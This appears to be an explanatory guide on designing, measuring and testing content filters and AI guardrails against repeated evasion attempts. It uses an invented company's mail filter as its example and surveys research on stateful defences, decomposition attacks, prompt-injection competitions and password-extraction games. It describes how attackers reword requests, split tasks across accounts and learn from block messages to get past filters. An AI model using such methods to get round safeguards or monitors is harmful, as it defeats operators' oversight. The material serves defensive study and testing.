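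| Task | One goal pursued by several people or agents | Anyone who splits the goal into parts that look unrelated | People with similar but harmless goals |

For company mail, counting attempts by account works well because staff can't easily open a second one. A public chatbot that asks only for an email address should also count by payment method, if it has paying users. For agents, attempts should be counted by task, because one agent can hand a blocked step to another that starts a new session.

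A plain count of denials doesn't work for a whole organisation. If 1,000 people each send 50 mails a week and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, it makes 500 mistakes a week. At this level, the operator should look only for similar denials, for example when mails from six people on one team to the same supplier all bounce.

### Group similar denials

Three blocked mails can have different causes. The colleague with the pond may have sent the same mail three times because she thought the mail server was broken. A busy buyer may have run into three unrelated mistakes. Or the employee may have sent three versions of one mail, each with a different name for the project, which looks much more like an attempt to find wording that the filter allows.

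The filter can group emails that go to the same recipient, share an attachment or have similar meanings. To compare meanings, it can use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Within a group, each altered version counts as a new attempt, but an unchanged copy needn't count if the filter always treats the same text the same way. The group should also include emails that got through, because a series of blocks that ends in a delivery may be a leak.

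Grouping doesn't reveal intent, since the colleague may reword her mail too.

### How many honest people a limit catches

Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of honest requests, independently of one another, and counts every denial. An honest user who sends 50 requests a week has exactly $k$ of them blocked with probability

$$\binom{50}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{50-k}.$$

This gives 60.5% for no denials, 30.6% for one and 7.6% for two, which leaves about 1.4% for three or more. With 1,000 such users, a limit of three denials a week flags about 14 honest people weekly. Over a year, each of the 1,000 users has about an even chance of being flagged at least once.

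| Denials in a week that trigger a flag | Honest user with 50 requests | Honest user with 200 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 60% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 32% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 5% |

A limit that suits an ordinary user is too strict for someone who sends many requests. The operator could raise the limit as a user sends more requests, but then an attacker could raise it by sending harmless ones.

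Real mistakes also cluster, because a filter that wrongly blocks one mail about herons will wrongly block the next. Suppose a tenth of the staff write about birds, ponds or nesting boxes, and the filter wrongly blocks 10% of their mail and nobody else's. The average error rate is still 1%, but each of these people now has an 89% chance of three or more denials in a week. The filter flags about 89 people instead of 14, mostly the same people every week.

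Resending makes this worse, because if every honest user resends a blocked mail twice unchanged, one mistaken block produces three denials. The chance of at least one mistaken block in 50 requests is 39%, so counting unchanged copies would flag more than a third of the staff each week.

An attacker who knows about the weekly limit can stop at two denials a week and still make 104 failed attempts a year. A second limit of 15 denials in 13 weeks would flag this attacker in the eighth week. An honest user who makes 50 requests a week would reach it in about 0.3% of 13-week periods, if the filter's errors are independent. Both periods should be rolling, so that attackers can't wait for the count to reset.

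### Respond as if most flagged people are honest

Suppose one of the 1,000 users is trying to leak something and always reaches the limit of three. In a typical week, the filter flags about 15 people, and 14 of them are honest. If mistakes cluster as described above, it flags about 90, and 89 of them are honest. Automatic suspension would mostly punish honest users.

A delay is milder, but its effect depends on how many attempts the attacker needs. The lowest median in Lowd and Meek's spam tests was about 9,000 queries, which would take two months at ten minutes per attempt. An employee who needs 20 attempts would finish in under four hours.

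When someone reaches the limit, the company could start by having the mail desk read the whole series. If the series consists of altered versions of one mail, the filter holds further versions until someone has read them, while the sender's other mail goes out as usual. Only a person who has read the mails can suspend an account. If the filter made a mistake, the desk should fix the rule or exempt the harmless subject so that the same colleague doesn't soon reach the limit again.

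### From one account's history to everyone's

Much of the early research on stateful defences concerned image classifiers. An attacker sends thousands of nearly identical pictures to find a slight alteration that makes the classifier mislabel the image. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual countermeasure. The service stores earlier queries, compares each new one with them, and rejects the query or bans the account if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

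In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) kept a separate history for each account. Their system measured the average distance between a new picture and the 50 most similar earlier ones. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures arriving in random order.

Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one triggered 288 detections on average and the other 6,377. If the attacker loses an account with each detection, even the first attack needs hundreds of accounts. The best attack designed to avoid detection succeeded in 76% of trials and triggered 97 detections on average. If the service kept queries for 100 hours, running this attack from one account without being caught would take over a year.

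Chen and colleagues also suggested banning an account only after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell which query led to the ban. A content filter's operator could delay a suspension for the same reason, though more requests might get through in the meantime.

The 0.1% rate depends on honest users sending unrelated pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that a series of stills from a security camera may look like an attack, much like the colleague's mails about the pond. It also describes a defence that flags accounts with many queries on which the classifier is almost undecided. A semantic classifier could similarly flag accounts with many requests that score just below its blocking threshold, but a sender who gets that close may already be about to succeed.

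Counting by account fails if attackers can easily get many accounts. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed that attackers control many accounts and internet addresses, so their system compares each query with those of all users. It stores a fingerprint of each picture, made of short codes that can't be turned back into the picture. It rejects matching queries instead of banning accounts, and deletes the stored fingerprints every day or two.

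The defence detected most of the tested attacks after two to six queries. Attackers who kept going succeeded 0% of the time, compared with 78–100% under the earlier per-account design. But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) found that attackers could also use the rejections and bans of such defences as feedback.

Text is harder to defend this way because a reworded email can share almost no words with the first version, whereas an altered image has to stay close to the original. The attacks on images also needed thousands of queries, which gave the defence plenty to compare, while an employee who finds a nickname that gets through on her fourth attempt leaves only three denials.

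### Group by purpose, or remember attacks

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models without using accounts. It compares requests by their apparent purpose and is meant to catch people who split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. One model is trained to place questions that serve the same harmful purpose close together, even if they are about different subjects. A second model, which is not trained further, keeps TwinGate from flagging people who merely ask about the same subject.

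In its own tests, TwinGate recognised over 76% of the harmful purposes and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Attackers who adapted to it succeeded 18% of the time. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, a rate of 0.2% would still mean 2,000 wrongly flagged requests a day.

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that stores descriptions of attacks instead of counting a sender's attempts. Each entry describes a method of attack, the conditions for blocking it, and similar requests that the guardrail should allow. An entry for Heron might read: "Block mails that describe the unreleased housing to an outsider, whatever name they use. Allow mails about birds, ponds and nesting boxes." When a request arrives, the guardrail retrieves the entries that seem relevant, discards those that don't apply, and uses the rest to decide whether to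 block the request.

Earlier guardrails with a memory stored only what to block, so they tended to refuse anything that resembled a past attack. On a benchmark of agent tasks, MEMBRANE refused 7–14% of harmless requests, compared with 28–53% for other guardrails with a memory and 73–85% for fixed ones. The benchmark pairs harmless requests with harmful ones, so these rates would probably be lower in ordinary traffic. At the benchmark rates, a user who made 50 harmless requests a week would have at least one blocked almost every week.

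Choi and colleagues froze the memory during the main tests. When they let it grow during tests on a type of attack the guardrail had never seen, the guardrail's combined score for blocking attacks and allowing harmless requests improved in 11 of 12 trials. An attacker who opens a new account still faces the same memory, which is an advantage over counting attempts by account. But the operator can't tell from the memory that one person has been trying all week.

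### Attackers whose identities can't be linked

Suppose the Heron company opens a chatbot for suppliers, and anyone can register. The chatbot refuses to describe the new product, but it will tell a supplier the housing's size, the material or the delivery month. Someone registers three times, asks one question from each account and puts the answers together.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask whether any stateful defence can stop this. In their model, the attacker wants to complete a task that the service would refuse if asked directly. The attacker's own language model can't do the task alone, but it can split it into requests that the service would allow individually. Honest users make the same requests for their own reasons.

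In the model, the defender sees every request so far and knows exactly which identities the service can link. The ideal defender also has unlimited computing power and can know exactly which piece of which task each request supplies, but it doesn't know who ends up with the answers. Three suppliers who each ask one question leave the same record as one person who asks those questions from three accounts, so any rule has to treat the two cases alike.

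**Without retries.** To stop a task, the defender has to withhold only one piece, and the cheapest to withhold is the one that the fewest honest users want. Let $D$ be the number of honest requests for that piece, added up over all tasks, and let $B$ be the average number of honest requests that the defender is willing to block. If nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from honest ones, the lowest possible attack success rate is

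$$\max\left\{0,\ 1-\frac{B}{D}\right\}.$$

Suppose 40 honest suppliers ask about the size, 25 about the material and 10 about the delivery month, so $D = 10$. If the company is willing to wrongly block one supplier on average, it can withhold the delivery month from everyone one time in ten, so the attacker succeeds 90% of the time.

The defender does much better if honest users return under identities it recognises while the attacker uses new ones, because it can then block newcomers. In the paper's data, stopping every attack this way meant blocking about 0.8% of the honest requests for the same pieces, compared with 17.5% when honest users also appeared under new identities each time.

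**With retries.** Now let everyone try each piece up to $R$ times. Let $\beta$ be the share of honest requests that the defender blocks, including retries, and $d$ the share of honest users who want one of the cheapest pieces. The lowest possible attack success rate becomes

$$\max\left\{0,\ 1-\frac{\beta}{d\,\bigl(R-(R-1)\beta\bigr)}\right\}.$$

With $d = 5\%$ and $\beta = 1\%$, this is 80% for one attempt and 96% for five. Part of the increase arises because the formula counts mistakes by request, so an honest supplier who needs the withheld piece and also tries five times counts as five mistakes. Sun and colleagues show that if each such person counts only once, the result no longer depends on the number of retries.

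Retries also let the attacker learn which wordings and identities get through. If the best version of a request for piece $i$ passes with probability $r_i$, the chance of getting every piece within $R$ attempts each is

$$\prod_i \left[1-(1-r_i)^R\right].$$

If an attacker needs three pieces and each attempt at a piece has a 30% chance of success, the chance of getting all three is 2.7% with one attempt per piece, 58% with five and 92% with ten. The defender can prevent this only by blocking every version of at least one piece, which also blocks people who need that piece for honest work. The defender also learns far less from blocks than the attacker does, because it can't tell from a block whether it stopped an attacker or an honest supplier.

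### Ten policies and a learner

To test this, Sun and colleagues wrote programming tasks in cybersecurity and ran them only in an isolated environment. They kept 91 tasks that the service refused outright but that an attacker could complete from separate answers. These tasks had 365 pieces. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces and a large set of unrelated requests. A policy could wrongly block at most 1% of the harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of the unrelated ones.

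None of the ten policies stopped the attacks within these caps. One of the ten applied no defence, and another had privileged access to the exact list of which request supplies which piece. The table shows selected results for one attempt on task families reserved for the final test.

| Policy | Attack success rate | Harmless requests for the same pieces blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
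| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Language model that reads a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Matching each request to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% (over the cap) |
| Exact list, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% (over the cap) |
| Exact list, one record per linkable identity | 100% | 0% |

TwinGate did worse here than in its own tests. The later study included many honest requests for the same pieces, and the setting chosen to stay within the caps blocked nothing. (Bowen Sun is the first author of both papers.)

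The attacks were tested on eleven task families that no defence had seen. With about twelve honest requests per attack request, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt against every policy within the caps, and always within two attempts. With only one honest request per attack request, the best policy within the caps held attack success to about 40% for one attempt and 84% for five.

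A separate experiment tested how much an attacker can learn from seeing only whether each request was allowed. The attacker could vary the wording, the identity and the amount of harmless padding. It chose among these options using Thompson sampling, a standard method that favours options with good results so far but keeps trying others. Across 3,072 simulated settings, the median attack success rate was 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never changed approach. An attacker who knew the true odds from the start reached 99.8%.

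The bleak result depends heavily on the caps. If one honest request in a thousand asks for one of these pieces, blocking 22.3% of them affects about 22 honest requests in 100,000. An operator guarding against severe harm might accept that, but no operator has the exact list that this policy used. Sun and colleagues also constructed the traffic themselves, so their results show how such attacks can defeat a defence, but not how often they do.

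### What carries over to rewording

The study's central proof depends on tasks being split into harmless-looking parts. No single request is forbidden, so even a perfect understanding of each one doesn't help. Rewording is different because when the employee writes "the bird project" for "Heron", her mail still contains everything the policy forbids. A filter that understood the mail and knew who was reading it could block every version without any record of earlier attempts. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a good defence against rewording, and the figures for wrongly blocked requests don't apply to such a defence.

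The results on learning still apply here. A reworded request is like a task with only one piece, so the formula for retries becomes $1-(1-r)^R$. A sender can use yes-or-no replies alone to find a wording that works, and can avoid a per-account count if new accounts are easy to get. The operator still can't tell from a block whether it was correct.

Some reworded mails resemble the case in the proof, because the same sentence about "the bird project" could come from the project team or from facilities. An operator needs other information to tell which, such as who has access to the Heron files.

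### How many denials an agent gets

An agent can collect dozens of denials in a few minutes, so a weekly limit is too slow. Claude Code's limits are three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and users can't change them, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*.

At either limit, auto mode pauses and the program goes back to asking the user about actions. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action the program asks about. The total lasts for the session and resets only after it reaches 20 and causes a pause, so a user who then approves the action allows the agent another 20 denials before the total causes another pause.

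Independent mistakes would hardly ever trigger these limits. At the false-block rate of 0.4% that Anthropic measured, the chance that three given actions in a row would all be wrongly blocked is about 1 in 16 million, and an agent would take about 5,000 actions on average to accumulate 20 wrongful blocks. An honest agent that reaches a limit has probably been wrongly blocked for the same reason each time. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure, which an administrator can supply.

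According to Anthropic's engineering account of auto mode, the program ends an unattended run if there is no human to ask. But according to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. In most sessions the agent also receives the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration", which is a level 4 disclosure on the scale. An operator who leaves agents running overnight should therefore add a separate limit that stops the task and saves the record for someone to read.

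Asking a human is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

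The company was studying its own product, and the testers saw a routine prompt rather than a warning about repeated denials. A reviewer who sees the whole series of blocked actions may do better. Still, the decline over a session is a good reason to keep reviews few and to show the reviewer what the agent tried before.

### What linkage costs in privacy and access

To count one person's attempts, the operator has to identify which requests came from that person and keep a record of them. A filter will wrongly block some questions about illness, debts and leaving a violent partner, so a list of someone's blocked requests can reveal more about them than the rest of their history.

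Chen and colleagues warn against storing queries longer than necessary, and their system keeps a list of numbers instead of each picture. The fingerprints in *Blacklight* reveal less, because nobody can turn them back into pictures. But someone with access to the system could still check whether a particular picture is in the store. A shared store can also reveal one user's requests to another, as the check for near-identical requests did. An operator can reduce these risks by deleting records as soon as the counting period ends and letting only the people who review flagged series read the text.

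Stronger identification keeps some people out. A service that requires a payment card excludes people who don't have one, and someone who contacts a newspaper in confidence may not want to give a phone number. Linking attempts by internet address avoids both problems but can treat everyone in an office or a library as one person.

Charging for accounts deters attackers less than one might hope. At a dollar each, the 97 accounts in Chen and colleagues' best attack would cost $97, which a determined attacker can easily afford. Treating new identities with suspicion can work better, at least against an attacker who doesn't retry, but it also puts every honest user under suspicion when they first join.

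Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as one possible remedy. With such a credential, a user could prove, without revealing who they are, that they have made fewer than ten requests today. Someone still has to issue the credentials and make sure nobody gets more than one, so people without the right documents may be excluded at that stage instead.

The Heron company already knows who sends each mail, so it can link attempts by storing little more than the record of denials. The operator of a public chatbot without accounts would have to identify every user to catch a few. That operator may do better to limit what the answers can be used for, or to keep the secret where the chatbot can't access it, since neither requires knowing who is asking.

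## Test the filter against an attacker who reads its messages

The Heron company wants to know whether its new denial message, which offers a quote form and a reference number, also helps people leak project information. It can't tell from its log, because real leaks are rare and the company changed its limits at about the same time as the message. It needs an experiment in which only the message varies.

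### Change the message and nothing else

The tester sets up a separate mail domain and writes 200 scenarios. Each has an invented project whose codename is on the filter's list, and a draft that the filter blocks, such as "The Quillfeather prototype ships in May. Please quote for 400 housings." A language model plays the attacker, who has to get the recipient to understand which project ships in May.

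1. Freeze the filter's rules, and turn off any limit on denials that would end some runs early.
2. Set the attempt budget, for example ten mails in two sessions of five.
3. Run each scenario twice with the same attacker model and the same instructions. After a block, the attacker sees the company's real message in one run and the fixed string "Blocked" in the other.
4. Make sure that the status codes, response times and everything else the attacker can observe are the same in both runs.
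5. Run everything in random order, so that an update to the attacker model affects both versions alike.
6. Record whether any of the ten mails succeeded, and which one succeeded first.

The attack success rate with the real message, minus the rate with the fixed string, estimates how much the message helps this attacker. The filter has to make the same decision on the same mail in both versions. The number of blocks can still differ, because the attacker writes different mails after reading different replies.

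A pattern-based scanner is easy to test this way because its decisions don't depend on its messages. A guardrail built on a language model may read its earlier messages before making a decision, so its messages can affect what it blocks. The tester can avoid this by giving the guardrail a record of its earlier decisions without the messages.

If the attacker plants text for an agent to read, the agent and the attacker both see the denial. To measure what the attacker learns from it, the tester changes only the attacker's copy of the denial. Changing both copies measures the overall effect of switching messages, including cases where agents give up on the task. Man and colleagues changed both copies when they compared fixed and learned messages under the same decision instructions.

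The attacker should start with only what a real sender would know. An attacker who has already read the word list learns little from any denial, so the two versions would look equally safe. To find out how weak the filter is overall, the company should run a separate test with well-informed attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving human testers the details of every defence in the system.

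### Keep or erase the attacker's notes

To measure carry-over, the tester runs both versions again and erases the attacker's notes after the first session. The second session then starts with a fresh copy of the model and the original instructions. Human testers can't forget on request, so a new person has to take over. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Notes kept | Notes erased |
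|---|---|---|
| Real message | 39% | 33% |
| Fixed string | 30% | 28% |

Here the notes raise attack success by six points with the real message but by only two with the fixed string. If these differences were too large to be chance, they would suggest that the message gives the attacker information worth recording.

*Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that removing an automated attacker's memory cut its success rate from 93.3% to 72.0% and raised the attempts per success from about 12 to 25. The memory stored attack skills, so the result doesn't show how much an attacker gains from remembering denials alone.

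The defended agent may have a memory too, so the test plan also has to specify whose notes the tester erases. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time against agents with no memory of them. The rate fell to 6.2% when researchers planted memories of the attack failing, and rose to 81.2% when they planted memories of it succeeding. The tester should therefore reset the agent's memory before every scenario and handle that memory the same way in all four versions.

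### Give every attack a legitimate twin

In each scenario, a second language model plays an honest sender who starts from the same blocked draft and wants only the quote. It succeeds if the recipient gets the part, the quantity and the date without learning about the project. Like the attacker, the honest sender sees the real message in one run and the fixed string in the other, so the test measures how much the real message helps each of them.

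Without this twin, a filter that blocked all mail would get a perfect score. Man and colleagues' results show a milder version of this problem. They ran their guardrail on three language models, and Qwen3-32B looked safest in two tests where every request was harmful. On a benchmark that also had harmless tasks, agents guarded by Qwen3-32B completed 87.8% of the harmless tasks, compared with about 93% for the other two models. It also let through slightly more attacks on that benchmark, 13.7% compared with 9–10%.

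The tester should also use the same draft and recipient for both tasks. If the harmful mails were all about prototypes and the harmless ones about lunch, a filter could score well just by detecting the topic. They should also include some senders like the colleague with the pond, whose innocent mail contains a listed word.

### Check what arrived

The attacker model may report success because a mail got past the filter, even if nobody could understand it. The tester should give the delivered mails to a reader who has descriptions of twenty invented projects and must name the right project and the delivery month. A random guess would be right about one time in 240. If the reader is a language model, a person should check a sample of its answers. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated raters can be unreliable, and they checked their own attacks by hand.

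For an agent, the tester checks the accounts and files the agent can change. Man and colleagues' program checks them after every approved change, so it counts a payment that goes out as harm even if it is later reversed, but not one that was only attempted.

The agent's own report isn't enough to show whether an attack succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios. In 32 of them, an attack counted only if a program confirmed the harmful action and the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it. Participants made 8,648 successful attacks across all the scenarios.

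The tester also has to separate the filter's blocks from refusals by the model behind it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) identified blocks by the exact fixed string that its guard returned. The guard's share of all refusals ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on which form of the request it read. A tester who counted every refusal as a block could credit the filter with the model's refusals.

### How many scenarios are enough

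Suppose the attack success rate is 30% with the fixed string and 39% with the real message. If each version uses $n$ independent scenarios, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{n}+\frac{0.39\times0.61}{n}}.$$

With 200 scenarios in each version, the margin of error is about 9.3 percentage points. The true effect could be from a decrease of 0.3 points to an increase of 18.3, so the test doesn't settle whether the message helps attackers. With 500 in each, the margin is about 5.9 points and the range is an increase of 3.1 to 14.9, which makes a harmful effect likely.

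If the true rates are 30% and 39%, a test with 200 scenarios per version has only about an even chance of detecting the difference. With 500, the chance is about 85%.

Running the same scenarios in both versions can reduce the number of scenarios needed. Suppose that out of 200 scenarios, the attacker succeeds only with the real message in 26 and only with the fixed string in 8, while both versions give the same result in the other 166. The difference is still nine points, but the margin of error is now about 5.6 points, slightly better than with 500 separate scenarios per version. If the two results for each scenario were unrelated, pairing would gain nothing. A scenario repeated with small changes doesn't count as a new one, just as five rewordings of one seed don't count as five observations.

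Showing that a message is harmless takes more data. If both true rates are 30%, the company needs about 1,800 unpaired scenarios per version to reduce the margin of error to three points. It should decide before the test how large an increase it would accept, or it may be tempted to treat an inconclusive result as proof of safety.

### Fifteen thousand players against a password guard

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) measures security and the burden on users over whole sessions, with people as the adaptive attackers. The data come from an online game by the security company Lakera, in which players try to get a secret password out of a chatbot. Players must enter the password to reach the next level, so each success is verified without anyone judging the chatbot's replies.

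In October and November 2024, the researchers ran a randomised version and collected 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions from 15,448 players. Each player got one of three chatbots at random (a general assistant, a summariser or one restricted to a single topic), running on one of three OpenAI models. The three middle levels, each with a different defence, also appeared in random order.

One session is one player's attempt at one level. The attacker failure rate is the share of these sessions in which the player never gets the password. For honest users, the session completion rate is the share of sessions without a block. An operator can combine the two into a single score,

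$$V=(1-\lambda)\times\text{attacker failure rate}+\lambda\times\text{session completion rate},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on honest users, from 0 to 1. Pfister and colleagues also count the average number of prompts in successful attacks.

The test for false blocks used 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and 60 harmless ones written to resemble attacks, such as a question about how to protect a password. The table shows the results for the general assistant on GPT-4.

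| Defence | Attacker failure rate | Prompts per successful attack | Ordinary prompts wrongly blocked | Borderline prompts wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction to keep the secret | 20% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Same, plus a pattern-based scanner | 43% | 16.4 | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Same, plus a second model as checker | 39% | 13.9 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Long, detailed instruction | 93% | 33.9 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
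| Scanner, checker and long instruction | 78% | 86.6 | 1.9% | 26.3% |

The scanner blocked any prompt containing "password" or "secret" and any reply containing the password. More than half of the players who faced it got the password anyway, and it wrongly blocked about a quarter of the borderline prompts. But the researchers warn against ranking types of defence by these results, because they put more work into some defences than others. The combined defence had a lower failure rate than the long instruction alone, probably because only players who had beaten all three middle levels could try it.

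A defense can also harm users without blocking them. The long instruction rarely blocked harmless prompts, but it made GPT-4's answers about 15% shorter at the median. A session can therefore count as complete even though the user got a worse answer.

Pfister and colleagues also replayed successful sessions in which all three defences had missed the final prompt. Ending a session after three blocks by the combined defence would have stopped 75% of these attacks. But the players didn't know about this limit and might have been more careful if they had.

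As with the Heron company's weekly limit, the burden would fall mainly on people whose harmless requests resemble attacks. At the 26.3% error rate in the table, such a person has about a 51% chance of reaching three blocks within ten requests, if the mistakes are independent.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of a denial message. Each level's description hinted at its defence, and the scanner and the checker always returned a fixed refusal. The failure rate also counts players who got bored and left, whereas a person with money at stake might keep going. The method still suits the Heron company, which could assign each tester one of the two messages at random and compare whole sessions.

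### Why a failed search doesn't prove the filter safe

Later competitions have mostly targeted agents instead of passwords. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) used a successor to the same game, with ten agent scenarios. Players received a score from 0 to 100 after each attack, which is far more feedback than most filters give.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition with about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes, or roughly 3.4% per attempt. But a selected set of attacks reached a success rate close to 100% against most of the models within ten queries. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts and how much the attacker knew beforehand.

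In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. The Heron company can plot successes against attempts for its own test. If attacks still succeed for the first time on the ninth and tenth mails, a larger budget would probably find more.

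The organisers planned to repeat the competition because fixed tests soon go out of date. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model from the company Reflection, reports further rounds in 2026, most recently in August.

Nasr and colleagues show how far a weak test can mislead. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. With attacks adapted to each defence, they got above 90% for most of them. One defence that marks trusted text with special delimiters had a rate as low as 1% against a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% against an adaptive search. (Man and colleagues likewise found that fixed attacks understate the risk.)

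Even a good automated search can miss many successful attacks. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. If the Heron company's attacker model succeeds in 30% of scenarios, the filter can be evaded in at least that many, and a better attacker or a larger budget could succeed in more. If the model succeeds in none, the company has learned only that this attacker failed within this budget.

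The difference in success rate between the two messages isn't a lower bound in the same way. A stronger attacker might make better use of the real message, which would widen the gap. But an attacker who can beat the filter without any explanation would succeed equally often with either message, so there would be no gap. The company should therefore repeat the comparison with at least one other attacker model and some human testers before it decides that a message is safe.

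### What to watch once the filter is running

Four measures can show when the filter needs attention, and the way each one changes helps the operator decide what to revise.

| Measure | Revise the message if | Revise the rule if | Revise the limit if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials per completed task | The same people run into more denials on each task | More people get at least one denial | Honest senders reach the limit before they can finish |
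| Similarity between successive denied requests | Senders resend exact copies, or change only the detail that the message mentioned | Many unrelated senders get denials for similar harmless requests | Long series of near-copies continue before anyone reviews them |
| Attempts before first success | The number falls soon after a new message | The number falls although the message hasn't changed | Most successes come late in long series |
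| Appeals upheld | Few people appeal, although a sample of blocks contains many mistakes | Reviewers uphold a larger share of appeals against single blocks | Reviewers keep releasing people whom the limit flagged |

Suppose denials per completed task double, from 30 for every 100 completed quote requests in April to 60 in June. If twice as many people got a denial, the rule is probably catching something new and harmless. If the same number of people each got twice as many denials, they probably don't understand what to do next.

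The filter can measure the similarity between successive denied requests with the same embedding model that groups denials for the limit, but the operator should count exact copies separately from altered ones.

The operator should measure **attempts before first success** mainly in its own tests, repeated with the same attacker and budget. An average over successful attackers can mislead when few succeed. In one of Pfister and colleagues' setups, successful attacks on the combined defence took only 2.0 prompts on average, although 83% of sessions failed. If the average is low, the operator should check what share of attackers succeed before rewriting the rule.

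**Appeals upheld.** Monthly counts are often too small to interpret. If the mail desk upholds 5 of 20 appeals one month and 8 of 20 the next, the rate rises by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 29 points. The desk should fix a clear mistake at once, but wait for several months of data before treating a change in the rate as a trend.
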